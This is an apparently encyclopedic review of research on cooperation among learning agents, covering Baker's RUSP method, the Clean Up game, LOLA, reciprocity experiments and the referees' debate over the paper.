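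Cleanup remains difficult for much newer systems. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested current frontier models in a variant of the game. They cleaned at first, but over repeated trials more and more of them left the work to others. Each agent saw only its own apple rewards, so it could easily attribute a good result to its harvesting and overlook the cleaning that made it possible.

### How people play Clean Up

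Hughes and colleagues ran the game with 120 people in groups of five. Each group played seven episodes in which players could recognize one another and seven in which they could not, with half the groups starting in each condition. The players earned money for collecting apples.

Players cleaned little when they were anonymous, but when they were identifiable they cleaned much more and their groups earned more. Identifiable players also tended to take turns at the river, and groups that took turns more consistently usually earned more.

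Identifiable players had distinct colors and saw a display of how much everyone had recently contributed, while anonymous players saw only their own contribution. The experiment therefore shows the combined effect of knowing who is who and having a public record. Players in both conditions could also pay to fine others, and identifiable players could aim those fines at free riders more easily.

Hughes and colleagues reproduced the pattern with learning agents that had a built-in concern for reputation. These agents lost reward for cleaning less than the group average, and they lost about a fifteenth as much for exceeding it by the same amount. Like the human groups, they cleaned more and took turns more often when they could track individual contributions.

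They argue that anonymity should not affect cooperation under Baker's method, because his agents respond to the distribution of rewards, not to who receives them. They did not test RUSP agents, so this is a prediction. The argument also simplifies the method, because RUSP assigns weights to particular agents during training. In the grid games, each agent receives information about those relationships at the positions where it sees the others. The selfish evaluation removes those weights, so any remaining cooperation must come from what the policy learned earlier.

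The prediction may still be right for Cleanup. Hiding identities would change little if Baker's agents learned to clean regardless of what the others did, but it should reduce their cleaning too if they learned to reciprocate cooperation from particular individuals, as some did in his three-player Prisoner's Dilemma.

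## The paper's place in cooperative AI

Researchers had studied cooperation between artificial agents for decades before Baker's paper, but the subject got a research agenda under the name "cooperative AI" in 2020, the same year as the paper. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) wrote the agenda, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, for a workshop at the NeurIPS conference where Baker's paper appeared. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* defines the field as research that tries to help individuals, both humans and machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare.

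Dafoe and colleagues argue that cooperation depends on understanding other agents, communication, commitments, and institutions, which range from informal norms to legal systems. RUSP mostly concerns the first. Baker's agents learn to judge a partner by its moves, but they can't talk or bind themselves to a promise. Dafoe and colleagues also argue that research on agents with a single shared goal should be complemented by research on mixed motives, where trust and deception matter. They warn that agents can use their skill at cooperating to exclude others, as the two-agent coalitions did in Oasis.

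### The case against agents that always cooperate

Baker writes that agents trained only to cooperate might react unpredictably to defection, and that others could exploit them. He imagines two parties with partly conflicting aims, each sending an agent to negotiate a deal. He also imagines one agent working with two people who disagree. That agent should plan for the possibility that one of them won't cooperate.

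Later experiments with language models support the worry about exploitation. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models on three social dilemmas, rewarding each agent only for its own payoff. The models initially tended to cooperate, but training made them greedy in all three games. These greedy agents could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that was too cooperative when set to think only briefly.

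Baker's argument shows that training should include uncooperative partners. It is less clear that the agent itself must learn to defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma an agent can protect itself only by defecting, but a negotiating agent could also walk away, ask for a guarantee or refer the problem to a person.

Baker also considers the alternative of training agents on records of how people resolve their conflicts. He expects this to work in the short term but to reach a limit, because in the video game StarCraft II, self-play combined with human data far outperformed human data alone. The comparison is loose because StarCraft has a winner and a loser, which makes improvement easy to measure, whereas a social dilemma can have many equilibria that favor different players.

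Baker also acknowledges that agents able to choose defection may bring "a host of additional safety problems". It is harder to guarantee that these agents choose correctly than that agents which only cooperate do. An agent that misreads a partner may punish someone who did nothing wrong. Baker offers no solution.

### Earlier remedies

Before RUSP, researchers had tried to prevent mutual defection by changing either agents' rewards or how they learn. Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer (2018) included prosocial agents, whose rewards also count the payoffs of others. Kevin McKee and colleagues (2020) varied social preferences within a population. Baker considers these the studies closest to his own and notes that both raised group welfare without showing that reciprocity emerges. According to *Gossip Agents*, the altruistic agents in McKee's study also made outcomes less equal, because they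 in effect subsidized their selfish peers.

Edward Hughes and colleagues (2018) used inequity aversion, which lowers an agent's reward when payoffs are unequal. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, point out that such agents may limit the harm they do but cannot restrain purely selfish ones. Wei (2026), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined altruism with a preference for equality and obtained higher and more equal rewards than inequity aversion did in two games.

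Jakob Foerster and colleagues (2018) kept the rewards unchanged and modified the learning rule. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two agents, and J₁(θ₁, θ₂) the first agent's expected return. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to raise J₁ and treats θ₂ as fixed. Their method, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), changes θ₁ to raise J₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) instead, where Δθ₂ is the opponent's expected next update. That update depends on how the first agent plays, so the first agent can learn behavior that teaches the opponent to cooperate.

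LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, as Piche and colleagues recount, but the computation required grows with the square of the number of parameters. The method also needs access to the opponent's parameters or learning process. Zhou and colleagues report that it did significantly worse when it had to estimate them.

Their own agents, called Reciprocators, keep a running balance of how much a partner has helped or harmed them, less what they have done in return. They earn extra reward for helping a partner with a positive balance and harming one with a negative balance. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where all scores are negative, two ordinary learners averaged −1.98 each. An ordinary learner paired with a Reciprocator averaged −1.06, and the Reciprocator averaged −1.03.

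RUSP changes the rewards too, but only in training, and it never rewards reciprocity directly. Unlike LOLA, it makes no calculations about the opponent's next update. But training requires access to every agent's payoffs, because each agent's reward is a weighted sum of them. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* pursues cooperation without that information.

A single policy that must handle many preferences can be hard to train. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) describes an attempt to train one in the video game Agar.io, where the reward weights changed every episode and were given to the policy as input. Training was very unstable, and the policy performed almost the same whatever the weights were. The paper suggests the algorithm concentrated on the weights that made high rewards easiest to get.

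If something similar happened under RUSP, agents might cooperate in the selfish test partly because their stated preferences have little effect on what they do. Baker reports results only for selfish preferences, so this remains possible. But it would not explain why his agents treat defectors and cooperators differently.

### The precedent in game theory

The closest theoretical precedent is the 1982 paper in which David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that uncertainty about the other player can sustain cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds.

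A simplified calculation with Baker's payoffs shows why even a slight doubt that the partner will always defect can make cooperation worth trying. Suppose the game lasts n rounds, and the partner plays tit-for-tat with probability p and otherwise always defects. A player that cooperates first, then copies the partner, and defects in the last round earns 2n + 2 points against tit-for-tat and loses 2 against the defector. A player that always defects earns 4 against tit-for-tat and 0 against the defector. Trying cooperation is better on average when p(2n + 2) − 2(1 − p) > 4p, which simplifies to p > 1/n. The probability must exceed 10 percent in a ten-round game, but only 1 percent in a hundred-round game.

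A selfish partner can exploit this doubt by imitating tit-for-tat until the game is nearly over, because its first defection would reveal that it is selfish and end the cooperation. Baker notes that experiments with human players later supported these models.

In Kreps and colleagues' model, the players are uncertain about each other during the game being analyzed, and they work out their best strategies by reasoning. Baker's agents face uncertainty in training, where they learn by trial and error, and are then tested without noise. During training they are even unsure of their own rewards, because each agent sees only a noisy version of its own reward weights.

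The two papers also address different problems. Kreps and colleagues showed that cooperation is possible in a game where the standard theory rules it out. In Baker's game, which ends at random, cooperation is already an equilibrium, and the difficulty is getting learners to find it. The 1982 result makes RUSP more plausible but does not imply that the method will work.

### The referees' disagreement

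The four reviewers of Baker's paper disagreed about its lack of theory. One had a "why didn't I think of that!?" reaction and wrote that researchers had long thought reciprocity could emerge from this kind of learning but had not shown it convincingly. A second reviewer, also in favor, raised their score to 9, while a third raised theirs only to 5. The fourth found the justification unconvincing and asked whether anything in psychology, animal behavior or laboratory studies of people suggested that random rewards and unequal information should help.

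According to the meta-review of Baker's paper, two reviewers considered the work groundbreaking and the other two thought it was not ready. The area chair leaned toward acceptance but urged Baker to add context and a theoretical argument, because without them the paper risked looking like "unprincipled hackery".

Baker replied that he was motivated by an intuition that learning agents adapt to others when they lack information themselves. He said he would welcome a biological or game-theoretic account and would mention one as future work. The published paper's final remarks do not mention it.

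The dispute over baselines was more practical. Baker had compared RUSP only with selfish training. He answered that no one had claimed another method could produce both reciprocity and team formation, so there was no obvious baseline, and that testing many partly comparable methods could be a separate paper. He added that no reviewer had suggested a specific method, although one review named inequity aversion and reward shaping as examples.

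Baker explains why no other method could match every result, but comparing RUSP with another method on a single result would still have been informative. Without that comparison, the experiments show that RUSP does better than selfish training, but not whether a simpler change would do as well.

### When uncertainty lowers cooperation

Orzan and colleagues found that uncertainty had the opposite effect in their experiments. Two agents each hold four coins and either keep them or put them in a common pool. The environment multiplies the pool by a factor f and splits it equally, so a selfish player gains by contributing only when f is above 2. The game is a social dilemma when f is 1.5, and the players' interests coincide when f is 3.5.

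When agents saw f exactly, they contributed 78 percent of the time in the dilemma and 98 percent in the cooperative game. With noise added, those rates fell to 16 and 40 percent. The experiment differs from Baker's in several ways:

| | Baker, two-player test | Orzan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Uncertain quantity** | Weights on each agent's payoffs | Value of contributing |
| **Noise level** | Separate for each agent, which sees its own | The same for all agents |
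| **Rounds with one partner in training** | 10 on average | 200 |
| **Information about the partner's behavior** | Past moves, with memory | None, or a good or bad reputation |
| **Noise in the test** | None | Same as in training |

The lack of memory is probably the most important difference. Orzan's agents stay with a partner for 200 rounds, but in the basic setup they can't respond to anything it does, so reciprocity is impossible.

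Noise alone would not make cooperation worthwhile in Baker's game either. Two agents share a group in half of all episodes, and in those the average weight on the partner is 1/2, so the average over all episodes is 1/4. An agent with no other information would lose half a point of expected reward by cooperating in a single round. It can gain from cooperating only through how its partner responds later.

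Orzan and colleagues' other results fit this account. When they let agents see a partner's reputation, cooperation under noise rose from 16 to 33 percent in the dilemma and from 40 to 65 percent in the cooperative game. Their findings limit Baker's hypothesis but do not refute it. Uncertainty about incentives can help only if agents can learn something from their partners' behavior. They did not train agents with noise and then test them without it, as in Baker's selfish evaluation.

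### Cooperation from varied opponents

Weis and colleagues provide stronger support for the idea that varied partners matter, without using shared rewards. Their agents play half their training episodes against other learners and half against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy consists of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The payoffs are half of Baker's, so the dilemma is the same.

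The agents learned to cooperate with one another under two different learning algorithms. To cooperate, they needed to face varied opponents and work out from each opponent's moves how it played. Agents that faced varied opponents but knew in advance which one they were playing still defected.

Weis and colleagues attribute the result to mutual extortion. An agent that adapts to its opponent within an episode is open to manipulation, because the opponent can make cooperation the agent's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gains. To test this, they froze an adaptive agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. When they then trained two such extortionists against each other, each made the other more cooperative by trying to extort it.

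The last step was less reliable with advantage actor-critic, a standard algorithm that is closer to Baker's PPO than their new method is. Some pairs moved toward cooperation, then fell back into mutual defection.

RUSP seems to work by a different process from the one in Weis's study, although it also gives agents varied partners whose behavior they must interpret. Baker's agents sometimes learned reciprocity even when they knew their relationships exactly, whereas Weis's agents defected once they knew whom they faced. Reward sharing also gives Baker's agents a direct reason to cooperate in some episodes, which Weis's selfish agents never have.

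Weis and colleagues do not cite Baker, and a search for later work found no study showing mutual extortion in RUSP. One could test for it by freezing a RUSP agent, training a selfish newcomer against it, and checking whether the newcomer gets more than an equal share.

Their training pool is also close to the comparison that Baker's reviewers missed. Baker used a mixture of defectors and tit-for-tat players as a thought experiment but did not train agents on one. A mixture of random strategies can produce cooperation in the same dilemma, so it is an obvious baseline for testing whether random preferences add anything.

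### Later use of the result

Later papers have cited Baker's result more than they have tested it. *Gossip Agents* mentions it once, as an example of agents choosing their partners, a description that fits Prisoner's Buddy but not the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments.

In the reputation system of *Gossip Agents*, agents rate one another by fixed rules, see those ratings, and earn reward for being well regarded. They cooperated in about 95 percent of rounds in a 15-agent Prisoner's Dilemma, while agents without the system defected. Baker's agents received no such ratings or rewards.

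Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, cite Baker both for the argument that real problems are rarely zero-sum and as an example of reward sharing under uncertainty. They tested fixed teams whose members share rewards equally. In a 30-agent Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent knew its partner's team. When cooperating gave the partner twice what the cooperator gave up, the same ratio as in Baker's game, five teams of six learned to cooperate with teammates and defect against everyone else.

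This matches Baker's finding that equal sharing without noise never produced reciprocity. But when the benefit was five times the cost, Radke and colleagues' agents also cooperated with outsiders, even though the incentives still favored defection. This is further evidence that results from one payoff table may not carry over to others.

A search found no independent replication of RUSP and no attempt to train language models with it. The nearest equivalent for language models is Advantage Alignment, the remedy that Piche and colleagues tested, which is derived from LOLA rather than RUSP. It adds a term to the usual learning update. The term reinforces actions that benefit an agent's partner if the agent has recently done better than expected, and discourages them if the agent has done worse.

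Like Baker, Piche and colleagues sometimes replaced the opponent with an earlier version of the agent to keep training varied and stable. The resulting models cooperated with cooperative partners and punished greedy ones. The researchers then froze a trained agent and let a selfish learner train against it. This was a harder test than Baker's, which used fixed opponents. The learner failed to exploit the frozen agent and became more cooperative.
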